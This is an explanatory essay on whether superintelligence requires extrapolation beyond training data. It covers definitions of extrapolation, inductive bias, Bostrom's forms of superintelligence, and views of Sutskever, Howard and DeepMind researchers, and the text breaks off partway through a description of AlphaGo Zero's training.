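# Is extrapolation beyond the training data necessary for superintelligence?

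## What training distribution, extrapolation and superintelligence mean

In machine learning, extrapolation is good performance on inputs or tasks that differ from those a system learned from. AI researchers disagree about to what extent current systems can extrapolate, and about whether a system would need to do so to become superintelligent, that is, to outperform humans by a wide margin in nearly every intellectual field. People often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that superintelligence is impossible without extrapolation, that extrapolation would be enough to produce it, and that a lack of extrapolation is what currently limits AI. Part of the disagreement also arises because geometers, statisticians and AI researchers use the word "extrapolation" in different senses.

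### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and computer code. At each position, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, computes minus the logarithm of that probability as a penalty, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand. The result is a base model, which continues a text in a way that resembles its training data.

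Developers then fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and developers update the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Researchers dispute whether this training creates abilities or draws out those the base model already had.

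The training distribution is the range of examples from all these stages, together with their frequencies. Frequency matters because a model may learn nothing from a fact that occurs only once in a corpus of several trillion tokens. The distribution includes the model's own output as well as human writing, since in reinforcement learning the developers supply the tasks and the model generates the attempts. In most deployed systems, the weights stay fixed after training. A prompt can supply new material for the length of a conversation without changing them.

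### Extrapolation as geometry

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under the geometric definition, a system interpolates when a new point falls inside the convex hull of its training points and extrapolates when it falls outside.

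This matches ordinary usage in one or two dimensions, but not in thousands. If N training examples and one new example are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new example's value on any continuous feature is equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 values. It is the smallest with probability 1/(N + 1) and the largest with the same probability, so it lies within the range of the training values with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). If the examples have d independent features, the new one lies within range on all of them with probability ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d. For N = 1,000, this probability is 0.998 with one feature, about 0.135 with 1,000 features, and about 2 in a billion with 10,000. With 10,000 features, a new example falls outside the training range on about 20 of them on average, even though it comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

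The true odds of interpolation are lower still, because a point can be within range on every feature and still be outside the hull, just as the corner of a box lies outside a ball that touches all its sides. Some 29,000 examples would give a new point even odds of being within range on all 10,000 features, but landing inside the hull would take exponentially more. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. It shows that the training set must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples before new points tend to land inside the hull. At 100 dimensions, that is already about 11 trillion examples.

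They then tested real pictures, using a pretrained image network to turn each one into 512 numbers. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test pictures that fell within the hull of the training pictures. With 10 numbers, at least 90% fell within it in each of three standard datasets. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for the large ImageNet dataset and zero for the small photographs in CIFAR. They concluded that learning in high dimension always amounts to extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had reached much the same conclusion from the same definition.

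Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the count depends on the coordinates. Suppose that the data lie along a curved wire. A new point halfway along the wire between two training points is off the straight line that joins them, so it is outside their hull even though it is between them on the wire. To find coordinates that follow such curves, Bonnasse-Gahot took the activity of 128 artificial neurons in small picture classifiers and applied an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Compressing the activity to eight dimensions, and sometimes to four, preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and in that reduced space the vast majority of test pictures lay inside the hull. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull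 did.

Both measurements can be correct, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can move points into or out of a convex hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's classifiers were small, and the finding of only a handful of dimensions may not hold for language models. Either way, the geometric definition of extrapolation cannot settle the dispute about superintelligence. If every competent image classifier already extrapolates in this sense, then this kind of extrapolation is not the ability that sceptics find missing. Balestriero and colleagues themselves see a need for definitions more closely tied to performance.

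### Extrapolation as a change of distribution

The statistical meaning concerns the source of a new example rather than its position. Classical learning theory, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set it out, assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution D. The quantity of interest is the probability that a model h mislabels a fresh draw (X, Y):

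L_D(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y).

For a sufficiently restricted class of models, theorems limit the gap between this probability and the error rate on the training sample. The theorems assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training sample, so the limit is no longer guaranteed when they come from a different one.

The change can be mild or severe. In a mild case, a diagnostic program trained mostly on adults may be used in a children's hospital, where familiar kinds of patient appear in unfamiliar proportions. In a severe case, the new examples lie outside the support of the training distribution, which means they had no chance of appearing in training. This boundary is hard to draw for text, since almost any sentence has some tiny chance of appearing on the web. It is more useful to count an example as extrapolation if it is absent from the training distribution or extremely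 rare in it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) measures such changes by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Majumdar argues that a claim of general intelligence is incomplete without a specified distribution of tasks, and that an arbitrarily small shift can then overturn the claim by adding weight to tasks on which the system fails. It is reasonable to require a specified distribution, but small shifts have a limited effect. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.01 in total variation can lower the average score by at most 0.01, which would turn a pass into a fail only for a system already within 0.01 of the pass mark.

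### Extrapolation to new tasks

People who doubt that AI systems can extrapolate usually mean that a system cannot pick up a skill it never practised, rather than anything about hulls or distributions of pictures. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a scale for this ability as part of a larger argument that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills.

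Programs at the lowest level do not generalize, because nothing about their task is uncertain. An example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every position. Local generalization means handling new cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks. For example, a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs can sort ones it hasn't seen. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything before them. Humans were the only example Chollet was sure of. In 2019, before the present generation of language models,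 he doubted that any AI system had reached even the broad level.

His later textbook, Deep Learning with Python, illustrates the difference with a Moon landing. A neural network that learned launch settings by trial and error would need thousands or millions of launches to cover the possibilities densely, while engineers with a theory of physics need only a few. The textbook places all deep networks, including language models, at the local level because it regards them as curves fitted to past data.

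Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. System-centric generalization is success on situations that the system has not met. Developer-aware generalization requires that the developer has not met them either. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The individual puzzles could be new to the program, but its author knew the type and had in effect worked out the solution beforehand, so much of the intelligence was his. The same may be true when a laboratory studies the format of a test and trains its model on thousands of similar items. Humans generalize in both senses, since people now cope with situations that none of their ancestors met while the brain was evolving.

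### Why every learner needs built-in assumptions

Data alone never determine the outputs for unseen inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting the functions that fit the data. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of them. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. For any unseen input, these functions are split equally among the k possible outputs, with k^(n−m−1) functions giving each one.

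In their example, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen 4 map to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would predict that 0 maps to 0, using the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three observations, and it maps 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible output for 0.

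This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s. No learner beats guessing on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all conceivable problems with equal weight. A Santa Fe Institute news brief explains that an algorithm can be slightly better than another on most problems, but only if it is far worse on the rest. A learner can't get around this by studying which assumptions worked in the past. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as one data point in a larger learning problem, and the same count applies to that problem.

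The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised this difficulty with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that induction therefore depends on a prior distinction between "projectible" predicates, which we may extend to new cases, and the rest.

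Neural networks have such assumptions built in. One common type produces a chain of straight segments, and beyond the last training point it continues the outermost segment. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-unit network of this type on the curve x² between −1 and 4. Its error never exceeded 0.27 within that interval, but outside it the error grows without limit because the network continues in a straight line while the curve keeps bending. The same kind of network can extrapolate a straight line correctly if its training data are varied enough. Rocha and colleagues infer that a model is exact beyond its data only where its form matches the process that generated the data, and that in the known successes a human designer supplied the match. Exactness is a strict standard, however, and an approximate answer far from the data may still be useful.

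A more general assumption is that real-world data tends to follow simple rules. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. The no-free-lunch average gives equal weight to all possible datasets, and almost all of them are random noise that no short program can produce. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real datasets are far more compressible than such noise. They also found a bias toward simplicity in the models themselves. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simple number sequences, and even untrained models with random weights had a similar bias. Networks designed for images did well on tables of airline delays that the researchers had reshaped into images.

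Solomonoff induction, an idealized method from the 1960s, takes the preference for simplicity to its limit. It averages the predictions of every possible program, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If some 100-bit program predicts the data well, the average's total penalty will exceed that program's by at most 100 bits, however long the data run. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so it serves as a standard of comparison.

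When simplicity is measured by length of description, it depends on the language used. In a language with a basic word for "grue", "green" needs the longer definition. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this point and propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has, such as its installed software and the contents of the web. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different objection, that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas recent accounts of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of the one model that training selects. No known theorem links the simplicity of that one model to good performance on new data.

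A preference for simplicity is thus best seen as an assumption about the world. Evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that the assumption holds for the kinds of data people collect, though they distinguish this from success on data from a different distribution. The preference can still make extrapolation possible, because a learner that finds the rule f(x) = x, instead of a patchwork of separate rules that fits the same observations, can apply it to any x. How often language models find such rules is an empirical question.

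### Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at chess. The definition does not specify how the system achieves its performance.

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing group or individual across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as humans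 are smarter than other animals. Bostrom thinks any of these could in time develop the technology to create the others.

How much extrapolation superintelligence requires depends partly on which form is meant. A very fast mind, or a well-organized population of minds, might meet the definition even if no single mind handled novelty better than a capable human does. It would still need to handle novelty about that well, at least in fields such as scientific research, where new situations are routine. Only the quality form suggests an ability to handle novelty better than humans do.

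### How testers look for novelty

The direct way to find out whether a system extrapolates is to compare the test with the training data. Outsiders cannot do this because the leading developers keep their corpora and reinforcement-learning tasks secret. Even with access, a search for copied passages would miss paraphrases, translations and problems that can be solved the same way.

One substitute is to build new tasks and keep them private. Deep Learning with Python compares this to setting a brand-new problem to find out whether a student understands the subject or has memorized three years of exam questions. Chollet adds that the tasks should be unknown to the developers as well as to the system. A system that succeeds can't have recalled the particular answers, but it may still be familiar with the type of task, since a new puzzle may be an old one with different surface details, and developers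 can train on imitations of any published samples. Failure is ambiguous too, because a system that has the skill can still fail if the input format is awkward or the computing budget is small.

An easier way to test extrapolation is to ask a model about events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A model cannot have memorized the result of an election that had not taken place. But most elections resemble earlier ones, so a forecaster who knows how often incumbents win will do fairly well without extrapolating in the demanding sense. The model may also have access to the result, because developers may update it after the stated cutoff or give it web search. When the model is wrong, the event may have been unpredictable, so its score is hard to interpret without human forecasts on the same questions.

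Testing a system on unsolved problems gives the strongest protection against recall, although a solution sometimes turns out to have already been published in an obscure paper. A correct solution shows that the system produced something specialists had not. It may have recombined known ideas in a way nobody had tried, or generated many candidates for a verifier to check. Whether that counts as extrapolation depends on whether one compares the whole proof with earlier proofs or the ideas in it with earlier ideas. Failures reveal little, because human experts have failed on the same problems. Announced successes are also hard to interpret unless the testers fixed the list of problems in advance and reported every attempt.

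## The argument that extrapolation is the bottleneck, and six objections

Researchers who think AI lacks the ability to extrapolate seldom set out their whole argument in one place. A full version, which combines points from several of them, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence must do things that no human has done.
2. Things that no human has done are absent from the training data.
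3. Producing something absent from the training data takes extrapolation.
4. Present methods extrapolate poorly, and building larger models does not cure this.
5. Therefore extrapolation is the bottleneck in AI progress.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that extrapolation is necessary. They apply to any superintelligence, so they would hold even if today's models extrapolated well. Premise 4 is about the methods of a particular period, and a better training method could make it false without affecting the other three. The conclusion that extrapolation is the bottleneck also assumes that no other shortage slows progress more, which advocates usually leave unstated. None of the premises implies that extrapolation would be sufficient.

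For research, premise 1 follows from Bostrom's definition, since a system can't greatly outperform people at research without finding things they haven't found. The definition requires less in other work. A system that translated any contract flawlessly in a second would far outperform human translators, even though its translations would be of an ordinary kind. Premise 2 is true of human writing almost by definition. But a system that learns by reinforcement also trains on its own attempts, and one of those may be something nobody has done before.

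The argument works only if premises 3 and 4 are both true under the same meaning of "extrapolation", and such a meaning is hard to find. If extrapolation means producing any output absent from the training data, premise 3 is trivially true, but premise 4 looks false because language models constantly write sensible sentences that nobody has written before. If it means producing a new concept that no combination of known ideas would supply, premise 4 is plausible, but premise 3 is doubtful because many achievements that were new for humans may not have needed such a concept.

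### Sutskever on generalization

Ilya Sutskever mainly argues for premise 4. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, and was chief scientist of OpenAI before he founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem.

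He was puzzled that models did very well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He described a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. One of his explanations was that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with the published tests in mind, so training prepares models better for those tests than for real work. This would do little harm if models generalized well, because skills gained on test-like tasks would carry over to real work.

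Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought current models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and generate variations to train on. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered only that such students have "it", so the comparison illustrates the ability he thinks models lack but does not explain that ability.

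People might learn faster than AI models because they inherit much of what they need from evolution. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thought it unlikely for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. Because people still learn these subjects well, he inferred that they may have a better way of learning. But older abilities such as spatial reasoning may help with mathematics, so people can have an inherited advantage even in a recent subject.

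Sutskever suggested that humans have an advantage partly because they can reliably sense how well they are doing. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, because she can tell at once when she is driving badly. The machine-learning counterpart is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it will turn out. Sutskever expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he said that anything they can achieve can also be done without them, only more slowly. He regarded poor generalization as the deeper problem.

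He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power. He was sure that another hundredfold increase in scale would make some difference, but he doubted that it would transform what models can do. The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation for little learning per attempt. He expected current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out". This is an experienced researcher's judgement about models that did not yet exist, and he offered no measurements to support it. He also declined to describe the alternative he had in mind.

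His picture of superintelligence changes the role of premise 1. He imagines a system like an extremely gifted fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system need not have done anything unprecedented by the day of its release. He thought a system that could learn as well as a human, and become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. He took humans as proof that such learning is possible, though he noted that neurons may do more computation than people assume. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that his company had raised $7 billion and was close to releasing its first model. Unnamed experts told the newspaper the model could update its weights while reading a document. That would be a step toward the learner he described, but the report contained no test results.

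### Open-endedness as a requirement

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for the necessity claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). By superhuman intelligence they mean a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Human societies build up knowledge and technology by inventing new things without end. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system that surpassed these societies would have to do the same, and so must be "open-ended".

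They define the term for an observer who watches a system's outputs one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
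- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, some later output will be harder for it to predict. Learnability means that the more outputs the observer has seen, the better it predicts later ones. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned that the picture is random, nothing later is harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels isn't learnable, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

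Whether a system's output is new and instructive depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them. An aerospace engineering student would find them new and instructive, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them.

By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer able to model the dataset. The data must be learnable, since the model learned them, and an observer who also learns them will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. Human readers may not notice this because they forget earlier material before they reach that point. Hughes and colleagues doubt that more text would help, because people rarely record the full process of discovery, including guesses and failed attempts. In 2024, they expected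 improvement from passively collected data to level off soon.

They allow exceptions for models that developers retrain on new data, including data the models generate, and for models that recombine material supplied in a prompt, if something outside the model checks the result. Reasoning models partly fit the first exception because they learn from their own attempts, so the conclusion about models trained only on fixed data does not automatically apply to them.

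The definition is also too demanding to be a strict requirement for superintelligence. If a system's inventions became too complicated for any human to learn from, it would stop being open-ended for human observers, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss human oversight. It would be no less capable, though. A system could also surpass people in every field and then stop improving, and it would still be a superintelligence. Hughes and colleagues classify some systems as open-ended only for a time. One is AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion variants of simulated tasks and kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before it began to level off.

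Open-endedness also differs from extrapolation because it is a property of a whole process, not necessarily of the neural network inside it. POET, another of their examples, gradually changes simulated terrains while it trains agents to cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Each change is small, so earlier terrains are a good guide to the next. Some agents eventually cross terrains that no agent could master through direct training. Such a process can get far from its starting point without a large leap at any step. Hughes and colleagues thought that open-ended AI might be only a few steps away once language models were combined with such methods.

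### Speed of adaptation in place of generality

Some sceptics of current methods reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. One is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level AI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), he and his co-authors propose that the field aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

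Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people only seem general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every computable environment. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

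Both sides can be right, since one describes an idealized brain and the other describes one limited to the resources of a lifetime. The reply is a weaker objection to the goal of superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition covers only domains of interest. People's failure at tasks nobody cares about therefore doesn't count against that goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a good argument against a system that learns every task separately, but a single skill such as arithmetic is useful for an enormous number of tasks. They accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, but warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. They think protein folding and laundry folding, for example,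 should be done by different AIs.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that language models are the right basis for fast adaptation, partly because errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability that a text of n tokens has no errors is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The formula doesn't account for corrections, but a model that checks its work can notice a mistake and fix it. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that build an internal model of how the world behaves and use it to plan.

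A measure based on adaptation casts doubt on premise 3, because a system that can practise and learn quickly may not need to perform an unfamiliar task well straight away. The important questions would then be how much practice it needs and whether the learning lasts. The proposal is unfinished as a test because Goldfeder and colleagues do not define which tasks are useful or say whether speed should be counted in hours, examples or computation. Those choices could reverse a comparison, since a program that plays millions of practice games in a day learns quickly when speed is measured in hours but slowly when it is measured in games.

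### Six objections and what they attack

| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| New combinations of known ideas may be enough. | Premise 3, if extrapolation means more than recombination |
| A system can generate many candidates and keep those that a verifier accepts, so search can replace insight. | Premise 3, because something new can turn up without a leap by the generator |
| Developers can widen training until little that matters lies outside it. | Premise 2, because unprecedented achievements would come to resemble practised tasks |
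| Many fast copies of human-level minds would count as a superintelligence. | Premise 1, because no single copy would need to surpass human ability |
| Systems that extrapolate poorly could build systems that extrapolate well. | The step to the conclusion, because progress could continue before anyone solves the problem |
| Computing power, data or physical experiments may be tighter limits. | The unstated assumption that no other shortage slows progress more |

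The objections about automated AI research and tighter limits are compatible with extrapolation being necessary, but if they are right, its absence is not what holds AI back now. The other objections challenge necessity, but even if they succeeded completely, extrapolation could still be the bottleneck. A country can manage without railways and still gain more from building them than from any other investment. Similarly, better extrapolation might be the most valuable improvement available to AI developers even if they could reach superintelligence more slowly without it.

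### Whether recombination is enough

On a podcast in March 2026, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher who helped develop early language models, sharply distinguished recombination from extrapolation. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects his remarks. Howard thinks that language models are good at combining remembered ideas in interesting ways, and that nobody yet knows how much they can achieve by doing so, because their training data cover so much of human knowledge. He does not think they can work well outside the range of that data. Several times a day, he says, a model that has been helping him cleverly with his research suddenly fails to understand the most basic facts, which he takes as a sign that the work has left the training distribution.

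Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic had its model Claude write one for the programming language C. Howard says the company presented the work as independent because Claude had no access to existing compiler code during the task and wrote in a different language, Rust. He replies that the training data already contained many copies of LLVM, the widely used compiler software created by Chris Lattner. Lattner told him that Claude's compiler repeats a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that no other compiler shares. This is good evidence of copying, at least for that part of the program. But people have been writing C compilers for decades, so the example cannot show whether recombination could produce something that nobody has made before.

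One commenter answered that humans also do badly outside their own training distribution. This is hard to notice because people's experiences differ so much, and a problem that baffles one person may be familiar to another. As evidence, the commenter pointed to simultaneous discovery, in which nobody can solve a problem for years and then several groups solve it at almost the same time. The commenter's explanation was that most hard problems require combining about three to five ideas.

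A problem might need five ideas. It is practically impossible to solve while fewer than three of them are known. Once three are known, someone must recognize that they are relevant, see how they fit together and invent the other two. Once a fourth is published, only one is left to invent. Once the fifth is published, solving the problem only requires finding the ideas and assembling them, and several groups may do so at once. If most inventions happen this way, a system that recombined ideas very well could produce many things that no human had produced. Language models have an obvious advantage here because they know far more published ideas than any person does. The commenter considered the models weaker than humans at assembling ideas and at inventing missing ones, and did not know whether either weakness would last.

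Knowing the relevant ideas is easier than finding the right combination of them. Suppose a field has 10,000 published ideas and a problem needs five of them. There are about 830 quadrillion ways to choose five, and a computer that examined a million combinations per second would need about 26,000 years to check them all. Someone who already had four of the right ideas would have fewer than 10,000 candidates for the last. Successful recombination therefore depends on a good sense of which ideas belong together, or on a fast way to test combinations. That sense may have to work on problems unlike any in the training data, and then choosing the ideas would require extrapolation even if the ideas themselves did not.

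Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence than it seems. The commenter gave no count of cases to support the figure of three to five ideas. Several groups may also solve a problem at the same time because a new instrument gave them the same data. And the commenter's account includes people who invent the missing ideas before anyone combines them. At best, it shows that much of discovery is recombination, but it doesn't explain how the combined ideas arose.

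Another participant in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* applied this question to human history, arguing that nothing people knew in 30,000 BC could be "extrapolated" into microchips or travel to the Moon, yet humanity produced both without a teacher. The participant preferred to call this "creation" or "building". This history is a good reason to doubt that all the necessary ideas were present at the start. But people were also collecting new evidence throughout, from harvests, telescopes and laboratory experiments, so it does not show that anyone got to microchips from a fixed body of data. The commenter who had described simultaneous discovery similarly argued that people usually leave familiar territory in small steps and learn from each one. On that account, much of what Howard observes comes from two known limitations of the language models of early 2026. They did not keep learning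 after training, and they could work on a task for only hours, while an invention may take months.

Other replies questioned whether Howard's distinction explains anything. If "inside the training distribution" includes everything anyone has written and every abstract recombination of it, it is hard to name anything outside it. Saying that a model failed because it left its distribution explains the failure only if one could have predicted it beforehand. The participant who made this objection had found that models more often fail because the user has not told them enough about the problem. Given a detailed account of the aim and of earlier failed attempts, the same model could come close to the participant's own level or exceed it. Another participant had built a small private test in which models explored unfamiliar tools and then used them to turn one pattern into another. The scores depended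 much more on the software around the model than on the model itself. Like Howard's, these are personal reports without published data.

Another participant argued that extrapolation is a matter of degree. Even changing the tense of a memorized sentence takes a model slightly beyond what it has seen, so the useful question is how far it can go. The participant had the impression that this distance had grown over three years. A different participant called the claim that language models are fundamentally worse at extrapolation than humans an untested assumption, which might be true of one generation of models but not the next. A fair test would have to rank problems by their distance from past work before anyone tried them, then compare models with people who had the same information and time.

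Recombination is therefore a serious objection to premise 3 where progress consists of combining existing results. The objection is weakest for research that needs an idea that does not yet exist in any form, and nobody in the exchange could say how much research is like that.

### Whether speed and numbers are enough

Suppose that developers could run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher as capable as a good human one, each working ten times as fast. One copy would do ten years' work in a year, and together they would do:

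100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 researcher-years per year.

That is about 2,700 researcher-years every day. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers would need 1,000 years to match one year of that work. If an equally large population covered other fields as well, it would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Patel suggested in the interview that the copies might not need to do research. If instances of one model worked in every job in the economy, and each learned as it worked, developers could merge what the instances had learned into a single model. That model could do every job, which no person can, because people cannot merge their minds. He considered this a form of superintelligence that would not require AI to improve its own design. Sutskever thought that wide deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but expected competing companies to develop systems with different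 specialities. He called Patel's argument valid but disagreed with it based on intuition.

Both versions assume that the copies can already learn and handle new situations about as well as people do. If they can, a million researcher-years of their work would be an enormous resource, but models that make Howard's sort of mistakes might repeat them a million times. A human scientist also ends a year of research with skills and judgement she lacked at the start, while a copy with fixed weights has only the notes it can reread. The objection therefore still relies on roughly human-level extrapolation, which is missing according to premise 4.

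Speed and numbers also help in different ways. If a discovery takes 100 steps and each step depends on the last, a researcher who needs a month per step will take more than eight years. A mind ten times as fast would finish in ten months. Adding 99,999 copies would not save time unless they could split the work within steps, though they could work on other problems meanwhile. Steps that involve physical experiments may not speed up at all.

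Patel asked Sutskever what would happen with a million copies of Sutskever on a server. He expected diminishing returns, because good research needs people who think differently. A simple model shows why. Let q be the probability that a needed idea is within reach of a certain kind of mind at all, and let p be the chance that one copy finds it if it is. The probability that at least one of N copies finds the idea is then

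q × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

If q = 0.3 and p = 0.001, for example, a thousand copies succeed with probability 0.19 and ten thousand with probability 0.30. A million copies do no better, because this kind of mind never reaches the other 70% of ideas. A second kind of mind with the same q but independent blind spots would raise the limit to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and ten such kinds together would raise it to 0.97.

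Having many models may provide less variety than one would expect. Sutskever believed that models from different companies are similar because they are pretrained on much the same data, and that they begin to differ only in later training. He thought competition could add variety, since an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try something else. But a blind spot that all the agents share will remain whichever approaches they choose.

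Human history is the best evidence that large numbers of minds can produce new concepts. Many people developed modern physics over centuries by recording what they learned, testing it against the world and teaching it to their successors. A single mind of human ability, starting from nothing, would not have got far. Fast copies of an AI could repeat that process in much less time if their learning accumulated and they differed enough to find one another's mistakes. Without both, the figure of a million researcher-years would greatly overstate how much new thinking they did.

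## Programs that surpassed humans at Go and chess

Computer programs play Go and chess better than any human, so these games are a way to test whether unprecedented achievements require extrapolation. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had learned partly by imitating human experts. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a much higher level without using any human games.

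### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a program built around one neural network with random initial weights. Training repeated four steps:

1. The network takes a board position and gives a probability p for each possible move, along with a value v that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
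2. A tree search explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value found so far beyond that move. The other is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of earlier visits to the move.
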